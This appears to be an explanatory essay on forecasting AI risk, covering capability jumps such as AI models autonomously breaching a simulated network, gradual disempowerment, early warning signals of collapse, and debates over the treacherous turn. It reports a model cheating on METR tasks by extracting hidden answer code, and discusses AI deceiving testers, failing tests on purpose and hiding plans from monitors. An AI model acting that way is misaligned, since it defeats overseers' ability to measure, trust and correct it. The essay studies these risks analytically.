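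In computer chess, the rating of the best program on a Swedish list never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. That is some evidence that AI can improve smoothly over decades, but a ten-year threshold can miss large jumps in a fast-moving field. If programs gain 50 points a year, as Andy Jones estimated, a program could be 450 points ahead of the trend and still not count as a break. It would be expected to score about 93% against a program on the trend. A ten-year threshold suits pyramids and bridges better than AI, where a jump of three years could leave everyone unprepared.

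### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers who test language models have also argued about jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

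Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer to a sum with one wrong digit gets zero, just as random symbols would. When they gave partial credit based on how close an answer was to the right one, the same family of models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested that this kind of scoring could hide gradual gains.

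A task with many steps has the same effect. Suppose a model must complete 50 steps in a row, each step has the same chance of success, and any mistake means the task fails.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When the model's per-step reliability is between 80% and 90%, a tester will probably see only failures in a few dozen attempts at the long task. As reliability rises from 95% to 99%, the model goes from failing nearly always to succeeding more often than not. Someone who measured single steps would have seen the model improve all along and could have calculated roughly when the long task would become feasible.

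Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models carrying out long tasks made more mistakes when the text they were working from included their earlier mistakes, so the chance of getting each step right falls as the task goes on. But a model that notices an error can often try again.

Schaeffer and colleagues' reply explains the shape of the curve, but the jump can still be harmful. People who use a calculator need every digit to be right, and a burglar who must get through ten locked doors steals nothing if he gets through only nine. If the harm is all-or-nothing, an all-or-nothing score is the right measure of it, and a partial score is useful as an early warning. However, the right partial score is often easier to find after a jump than before it.

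### A simulated network

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a jump of this kind in computer hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

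Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route left by its builders for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

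Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. The test shows that the models can find and exploit a route through a well-built network, but not that they could avoid detection by a security team.

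NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the result as a jump. It can't count as one yet under AI Impacts' method, because there was no earlier trend to depart from. The institute was using Zero Energy for the first time and had tried only three models on it. A score that rises from 0% to 100% between two models could reflect a huge gain in ability or a modest one that happened to cross the level the test required.

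In the 50-step model, this depends heavily on recovery from errors. If a single error ends an attempt, an AI that is about 94% reliable per step is as likely as not to fail all twelve attempts, and its reliability must rise to about 99.9% before it is as likely as not to pass all twelve. Errors would have to become almost fifty times rarer, which is much more than a modest gain. But if the AI can try each step three times before it is stuck, raising the chance that a single try works from about 62% to 90% has the same effect. It is also possible that one step, finding the hidden weakness, was much harder than the rest. In that case an AI would always fail until it could do that step, and would nearly always succeed afterward.

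Finer measures give mixed results. The security company Irregular tested the same two generations of models on its own exercises and reported partial success rates.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

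These figures, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, show that the older model already had a good part of the ability. It carried out complete attacks about a quarter of the time and solved seven of the eleven scenarios at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its total failure on Zero Energy therefore made it look weaker than it was. AISI also noted that the model might have succeeded there with more time or different instructions.

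But the gains were uneven. Irregular had found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and the next generation then at least doubled most of the scores. Short, self-contained exercises could no longer measure progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved all 22 of medium and hard difficulty at least once. A forecaster who knew all these results in July could have expected success on a network like Zero Energy at some point, but would have had little reason to expect it within five months.

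The institute's easier networks had shown the intermediate stages. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version succeeded in three attempts out of ten and a later one in six. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, the success rate per step would have risen from about 96% to 98%. With ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. Still, success in three attempts out of ten on an easy network is a sign that models may soon complete attacks on harder ones.

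Pass rates also don't measure further progress once models reach the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both passed every completed run, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours with the older model to 15.4 with the newer one, and the median cost from $429 to $168.

### Can trends forecast AI?

Two researchers disagreed about whether AI progress would jump in written conversations in late 2021. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, expected AI progress to continue along existing trends. He argued that because many companies compete to improve AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse system that is already worth money before anyone builds an extremely valuable one. In 2018 he had made a testable prediction that the world economy would double in size within four years before it first doubled within one.

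Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought smooth curves would give little warning. A language model may improve very smoothly at predicting the next word, but nobody knows in advance which practical abilities come with each level of that skill. He also gave an example from human evolution, noting that human brains are built on much the same plan as chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon.

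Transatlantic flight partly supports both views. Airspeed followed a smooth trend, as Christiano would expect, but the record that people cared about jumped. The two views differ on whether forecasters can identify the quantity people care about and its threshold. The aviators knew that they had to fly 1,600 miles, but no one has a comparable figure for how well a model must predict text before it can, say, run a company. Christiano would reply that we don't need one if weaker systems are already running parts of companies badly, because their results would form their own trend. That depends on people deploying the weaker systems and on partial success being possible.

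Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one prediction that could test their views, which was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about two, so somebody who had found the two men equally credible should have moved from 50% to 67% in his favour. It is only weak evidence that progress is abrupt, because Google DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold a year earlier. Progress was faster than either man thought likely, but the score climbed through the range below the target instead of jumping to it.

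One trend that appears to support Christiano comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can finish half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, models would go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in about three years (five doublings, or 35 months). A forecaster could use this trend much as an observer in the 1950s could have used the range of rockets.

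The measurement has since become harder to make. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating, which it had caught more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes makes ability appear to grow faster than it does, while counting them as failures may make the growth appear too slow, because the model might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that failed on Zero Energy, so this uncertainty affects the period in which hacking ability seems to have jumped.

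### Jumps relative to what?

Google DeepMind has built its safety plans on a limited version of Christiano's view, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Roughly, they expect no large jumps in general AI capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If they are right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover which assumptions fail as capabilities grow. Developers can also prepare for the abilities that may appear over the next few increases in scale, without having to guard against everything at once. Shah and colleagues think a single leap from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

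Some of their evidence is about how closely results have followed inputs. One study they cite found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as computing power increases a millionfold. Another found that average scores across many tests are fairly predictable from the amount of computing used. But an average can rise smoothly even if individual abilities improve suddenly. If a hundred abilities each switch on abruptly, but at evenly spaced points, the average rises by one percentage point at a time. A sudden advance in hacking alone would not refute the assumption, which is about general capabilities, but it might still cause serious harm.

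To judge whether Zero Energy counts against approximate continuity, we would need to know how much more computing and research went into GPT-6 Astra than into GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the assumption, we would expect a large gain if these inputs rose tenfold, but it would be an exception if they hardly rose. The first nuclear weapons are hard to judge for the same reason, since spending on explosives jumped along with their power. The assumption also doesn't define "large" or "gradual" numerically, so a defender could stretch it to fit almost any result.

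Shah and colleagues say they assume nothing about how fast AI progresses in calendar time. They cite estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together these multiply the effective inputs by about eleven a year (4 × 2^1.5), so a tenfold increase takes a little over eleven months. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up. If that made the same growth ten times as fast, a tenfold increase would take about five weeks. A developer who planned to stop and test at every tenfold increase would then have about five weeks to find and fix a problem, even though progress relative to the inputs was as smooth as before.

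## AI and the slow weakening of society: gradual harm followed by collapse

AI could cause a catastrophe without first making a jump in ability. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms from AI could weaken societies for years, until a shock they would once have survived brought them down. If she is right, the risk of catastrophe might grow during a long period without one. But a society that was coping well would also go without a catastrophe, so we could not tell the two cases apart from that record alone.

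### Decisive and accumulative risk

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. In the usual account of how AI might cause one, a superintelligence does something abrupt and overwhelming. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an alternative. Under her accumulative hypothesis, no single AI system is that dangerous, but disruptions build up and erode the ability of markets and governments to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

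She compares the two using systems analysis, the tradition that produced World3. A disturbance enters a network of connected systems, spreads between them, grows through feedback and finally pushes the whole network into a different state. In the decisive case, the disturbance has one source. A superintelligence that gains computing power gets better at gaining more, and no other system can stop it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few sectors. Automated trading might destabilise markets while fake videos make voters distrust their government, and each problem makes the other harder to fix. Human reactions can be part of the feedback too, as when citizens resist an increase in surveillance and the government responds with more.

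Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

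This story doesn't isolate the effect of the weakening. The hypothesis is that a modest shock could destroy a sufficiently fragile society, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better example would be a shock that the world of 2025 would have survived but the world of 2040 does not. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much weaker the later world would be, and calls for computer simulations to develop the idea.

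She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since most of those economies recovered within a few years. The same connections that spread the disease helped vaccines from a few countries reach most of the others.

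### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require a final shock. It observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. People have influence through their votes and purchases, but also because others need them. Employers need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, because those that refuse will lose out. Institutions could then drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly as it was told.

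As a remedy, governments could tax the profits from AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. They point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway has remained democratic through half a century of oil wealth, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people.

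In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose control over what the economy produces and what the state does. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that survivors' loss of influence is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. A society could lose its last realistic chance to regain control without any visible change, even while the economy was growing and crime was falling.

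Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead examined effects on individual users. It analyzed real conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate is low, but this measure would not detect the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people could lose control of their institutions without a chatbot misleading anyone.

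Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs may organise, and people who feel manipulated may turn against the technology. Economists similarly complained that World3 had no prices. Jedlička's objection is a little too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies that profit from AI could spend some of the money on influencing politicians and the public. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the outcome depends heavily on that. Jedlička himself thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives.

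### How to tell weakening from resilience

Suppose a healthy society has a 1% chance each year of suffering a shock that destroys it. In a weakening society, the chance starts at 1% and doubles every ten years. After twenty years, the weakening society faces a risk of 4% a year, but its chance of surviving those twenty years was about 65%, compared with 82% for the healthy one. Twenty years without a collapse is therefore only weak evidence that a society is healthy rather than weakening, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 to 1.

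How a society recovers from smaller shocks may be more informative. Scientists have studied this most closely in systems with a tipping point, a threshold past which the system moves by itself into a different state. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear because plants hold down the mud, and the plants need clear water to grow. If fertiliser keeps washing in from farms, the lake may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn murky. Reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not clear the lake again, because the plants have gone.

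Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a thesis that includes a version of a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, explains why such a system might give a warning. Suppose that its normal level is r, and that it runs away if something pushes it above a higher level b. A simple equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = k(x − r)(x − b)

After a small shock moves the system away from r, the remaining distance shrinks at a proportional rate of k(b − r). As r and b move closer together, this rate falls towards zero. The system still returns to r after each small shock, but it takes longer and longer. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

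Nobody needs to disturb the system on purpose to detect this, because small shocks occur all the time. In the simplest model, x is the distance from the normal level, and each measurement is a times the last one plus random noise:

x(t + 1) = a × x(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a shock that remains one step later, so slower recovery means that a is closer to 1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance V of the measurements settles where V = a²V + 1, which gives

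V = 1/(1 − a²)

| Share of a shock left after one step (a) | Steps until half the shock is gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore look for larger fluctuations and for successive measurements that are more alike. Statisticians call this similarity autocorrelation, and in this model it equals a. Variance alone can mislead, because it also rises if the shocks get bigger. Doubling the shocks while a stays at 0.5 raises the variance from 1.3 to 5.3, about as much as raising a to 0.9 would.

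### Evidence from lakes and climates

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a rare experiment on a whole lake. Ecologists gradually added top predators to one lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. Dakos and colleagues also found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes they examined, including the shift about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. Some climates "flicker" between two states before they settle in the new one. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years began more than a thousand years before a wet period ended.

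Later results have been less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few genuine tipping points, and most of the indicators did no better than chance. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold.

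Early warning signals can also fail in theory. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signs, because a system's slow recovery before collapse shows up only after some kinds of disturbance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signs but never tip.

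### Studying only the systems that collapsed

The result for the eight climate changes is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose those periods knowing that an abrupt change had followed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how such a choice can mislead. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never drifting towards a tipping point, but it still collapsed by chance in 266 runs.

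Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise just before these collapses, although the underlying system had not changed. A population can cross the threshold by chance only if many unlucky steps come close together, and a streak like that looks like slow recovery. Boettiger and Hastings also tried a stricter method, which checks whether the data fit a model of an approaching tipping point. It raised no false alarms in the 266 runs.

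The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. It is easy to make a similar mistake about societies. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of societies that are close to collapse and in 20% of those that are not. If one society in fifty is close to collapse, a society with the sign has only about an 8% chance of being one of them. Someone who studied only fallen empires might find the 80% figure, but finding the 20% figure requires studying societies that were not close to collapse. Debt and corruption preceded the fall of many states, but many states that survived had them too.

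Financial markets provide one of the few tests of the theory on a human system. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that prices became more variable before every known crash it covered, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. It did not find the slower recovery that the theory predicts.

### Estimating the date of a collapse

Working out when a system will tip is much harder than showing that it is losing stability. In 2023 two researchers predicted that a large system of Atlantic currents, which carries warm water north, would collapse around the middle of this century. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other temperature records and other indirect measures of the currents' strength. The estimated dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700. For some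 versions of the data, almost a quarter of the estimates were infinite, meaning that the currents would never collapse.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to artificial data from a system that cannot tip, and it gave a date every time. The method assumes that a tipping point exists and that the pressure on the system grows at a steady pace. They are more confident in the evidence that the currents have become less stable, since that conclusion needs fewer assumptions. The wide range of dates includes some in the near future, so it is not a reason to relax.

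### Applying these methods to societies

Records of societies are much shorter than records of past climates. Suppose researchers measured public trust once a year and compared one period of 30 years with the next. If the year-to-year autocorrelation *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the increase would be about the same size as the standard error of the estimated change, so sixty years of surveys could easily miss it. Changes in shocks and survey methods over that time could also alter the results. Researchers would have to choose what to measure, because an economy might recover quickly from shocks while trust in the courts did not. There is also no second, unaffected world to serve as a control, as the neighbouring lake did.

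Unlike fish and ocean currents, people can react to a warning. Jedlička notes that customers who believe a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A warning could also lead governments to prevent the harm, as the warning about ozone depletion did.

Some collapses also give no gradual warning. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that a random shock can tip a system that is not approaching any threshold. It also notes that a rapid change in conditions can tip a system, even if the system never reaches the point where its normal state disappears. For example, a society might adapt to AI over fifty years but fail to adapt to the same change in five.

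For gradual disempowerment, the signals could even be misleading. If AI systems ran the economy and the government efficiently, both might recover from shocks faster than before, so a loss of human control would look like growing resilience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might eventually detect disempowerment, but only once researchers have defined it more clearly. Detection would require measuring who makes decisions as well as how stable the results are.

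*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating early warning signals as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a collapse is near. A practical way to investigate the accumulative hypothesis would be to compare recoveries from similar shocks, such as how long hospitals take to resume normal work after a cyberattack. If recoveries kept slowing, and slowed most in the places that relied most on AI, that would be evidence for Kasirzadeh's view.

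### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a rival account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. Methods may improve quickly, but adoption is slow because companies have to reorganise their work and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can cause serious harm. In their view, slow adoption leaves time to notice problems and respond.

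Narayanan and Kapoor take the harms in Kasirzadeh's story seriously, listing inequality, loss of trust, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. They recommend making society more resilient, for example by protecting the free press, and this would also be a sensible precaution if Kasirzadeh is right. They disagree with Kasirzadeh about whether people would correct these harms before they added up to something irreversible.

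Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied later in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that adoption was already fast, because doctors and other professionals were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also expected AI to speed up its own development. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that releasing a product is different from people changing how they work.

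In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement of what they agreed on, including that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. The two sides still disagreed about how likely this was.

The hacking tests of late 2026 don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which allows AI's abilities to grow much faster than its use. But slow adoption is a weaker defence against deliberate attacks. Criminals don't need to reorganise a hospital to attack it with AI, and a hospital that is slow to adopt new defences is easier to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses first, but this helps only the organisations that adopt AI in time.

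Extra time helps only if people know what to look for. If the danger is that change comes too fast for institutions to keep up, slower adoption reduces it directly. Under gradual disempowerment, slower adoption gives people more time to respond but also makes each small loss of influence easier to accept.

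## AI takeover: whether good behaviour by weak systems predicts that of strong ones

The slow weakening that Kasirzadeh describes can happen without any AI having goals of its own. An older argument concerns an AI that does have such goals. It behaves well for years because it is too weak to gain by behaving badly, then attacks once it can win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). If such a system is possible, a long record of helpful behaviour by AI may be poor evidence of how later, more powerful systems will behave.

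### The treacherous turn

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), summarises Bostrom's case. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. And most goals give a machine reason to gather resources, including those that people need to live.

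Bostrom argued that testing an AI in a sealed environment, and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times, would not be a reliable safeguard, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that it had to behave well to get out. It would reveal its aims only when it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to avoid causing alarm at its progress, and disguise its planning if it suspected that programmers were monitoring its inner workings. In one variant, the AI lets its programmers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

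A patient hostile AI would pass every test that a well-meaning one passes, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, however many tests there are. But a hostile AI might instead be impatient or clumsy. Suppose that before testing there is an 80% chance that an AI is well-meaning, a 10% chance that it is hostile and patient, and a 10% chance that it is hostile and clumsy, and that each test has a 20% chance of exposing a clumsy hostile AI. If the AI passes 20 tests, the chance that it is hostile falls from 20% to about 11%. Passing a thousand more would hardly lower it further, because the tests can only rule out the clumsy kind.

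The tests are worth doing, but they can't show how probable a patient hostile AI was before testing. Much of the dispute is about how else to estimate that probability.

### A comparison with the problem of evil

Danaher, a legal scholar, noticed that religious philosophers called "sceptical theists" argue in a similar way. Their opponents say that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, which is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reject that inference because they think people know too little about what goods are possible, and what those goods require, to judge what God might have reason to allow.

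In Danaher's view, Bostrom argues in much the same way as the theists. Testers infer that an AI is harmless because it seems harmless, and Bostrom objects that it may be cleverer than they are and have plans they cannot see. Danaher acknowledges some differences. God is supposed to have unlimited power and to have created everything, and the theists are explaining apparent evil, while Bostrom is explaining apparent good.

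Sceptical theism may have consequences that its supporters did not intend. Almost anyone who found a child tied to a tree and bleeding would call an ambulance. But if terrible suffering may serve a good beyond human understanding, a rescue might prevent that good. Critics say that sceptical theists should therefore have no idea when to intervene, though the theists dispute this. Danaher asks whether distrusting well-behaved machines has similar consequences. He says the comparison could mean that Bostrom's idea is absurd, or that it calls for far more caution than Bostrom recommends, and he does not choose between them.

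### Is the idea absurd?

If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already be doing so. Danaher suggested Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz in 2011, as candidates. Engineers constantly predict a machine's behaviour from its past behaviour, and this has worked reasonably well. Danaher argued that rejecting this inference for AI means applying Hume's doubts about whether the sun will rise tomorrow to one kind of machine, and treating outlandish possibilities as serious risks.

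The comparison with Hume isn't quite fair, because Bostrom gives a specific reason to expect a change, which is that a system with goals may gain by behaving differently when people are judging it. Even simple software can do this if its makers design it to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, but researchers had found high emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

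Watson is a better example for Danaher, because it would be absurd to suspect a quiz program of plotting. But accepting the idea of a treacherous turn doesn't commit anyone to that suspicion. To deceive its testers, a system has to predict how they will react and stick to a plan across many occasions, and there was no sign that Watson could do either. The probability of deception depends on abilities that people can measure, at least until a system is good enough to hide them. The objection does succeed against an unlimited version of the idea, in which every sign of weakness or friendliness might be part of the plan, because that version would fit any observation.

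### Does it mean stopping all research?

Danaher also concludes that if Bostrom is right, people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn. Even real benefits would not be reassuring, because an AI could help people for years as part of a longer plan. Danaher adds that this distrust is easier to defend than sceptical theism. If God created everything, then everything people see is some evidence of God's intentions, but people who observe an AI in a sealed environment see only what it does there.

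This conclusion depends on how likely the patient kind of hostile AI is, as well as on whether it is possible. In the example above, the chance that the AI was hostile was still about 11% after 20 tests because the patient kind started at 10%. If the patient kind had started at one in a million, enough further tests could have brought the chance down to about one in a million, and few people would stop all research over a risk that small. Danaher notes that a 5% or 10% risk might be enough, given what is at stake. That is reasonable, but anyone who relies on such a figure still has to justify it.

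Unlimited distrust also makes it hard to decide what to do, as it does for the person who finds the child. If an AI might want its programmers to shut it down, shutting it down might help its plan. Limited distrust is more useful because it directs people towards evidence that a hostile AI could not easily fake. They can look for tests that it doesn't recognise, examine its inner workings, and study weaker systems that are still bad at hiding things.

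### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that such evidence would be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers can test methods of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) only while AI is too weak to kill everyone or to prevent people from changing its goals. The methods must also work once AI could do both, when a failure would leave nobody to correct it.

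*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's online supplement, describes a way to test whether a co-worker called Bob would be a good dictator of the country. You first make him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could test an AI by trying to trick it into thinking it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI researchers could fool would be less capable than one with a real chance, and that being told about a weapon is not like having built one. A good theory of how AI minds work might let researchers use the test to predict what an AI would do with a real chance, but nobody would have tested the theory on an AI in that position.

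They also give an example from physics. Suppose aliens had offered Earth great wealth for delivering a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light, and destruction if the delivery failed. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have failed, despite the theory's great many successful predictions. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory could not explain.

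Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object becomes less accurate gradually as speed increases. The error is less than one part in 100 million at the speed of the Earth around the Sun, about 0.8% at a tenth of the speed of light, and about 7% at three tenths. At 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. Engineers who sent probes at gradually higher speeds would have found the problem long before it ruined a delivery. The aliens' bargain rules out such gradual testing, but the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI developers face the same restriction.

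### The ladder and the dragons

The book also compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is. This describes the incentives well, since four more rungs would multiply a company's money by 625 while everybody else shared the risk. But it assumes the disputed claim that we can learn nothing about strong systems from weak ones, because the lower rungs do no damage and the climbers can't learn about the top from them.

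Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with dragons to answer people who hope that AI will develop slowly. If you tried to enslave young dragons, their growth rate wouldn't matter much, because the adults would act together to kill you. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

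Among real animals, gentle behaviour in the young only sometimes predicts gentle behaviour in adults. A tiger cub that plays gently with its keeper may still kill someone as an adult, whereas a gentle puppy usually becomes a gentle dog. People know this because they have experience with adult tigers and dogs, but nobody has experience with an AI that could overpower humanity. The dragon analogy also makes a separate assumption, that AIs would act together as the dragons would.

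### More than one chance

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, responded that the book's division between before and after was too sharp. He thinks there will be many generations of Bobs. The first will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and one may become a real mayor and then run a province. A disaster without warning would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects that if alignment is failing, AI will cause growing harm well before it can kill everyone. People would have many chances to correct the problem, though he says they might waste them all.

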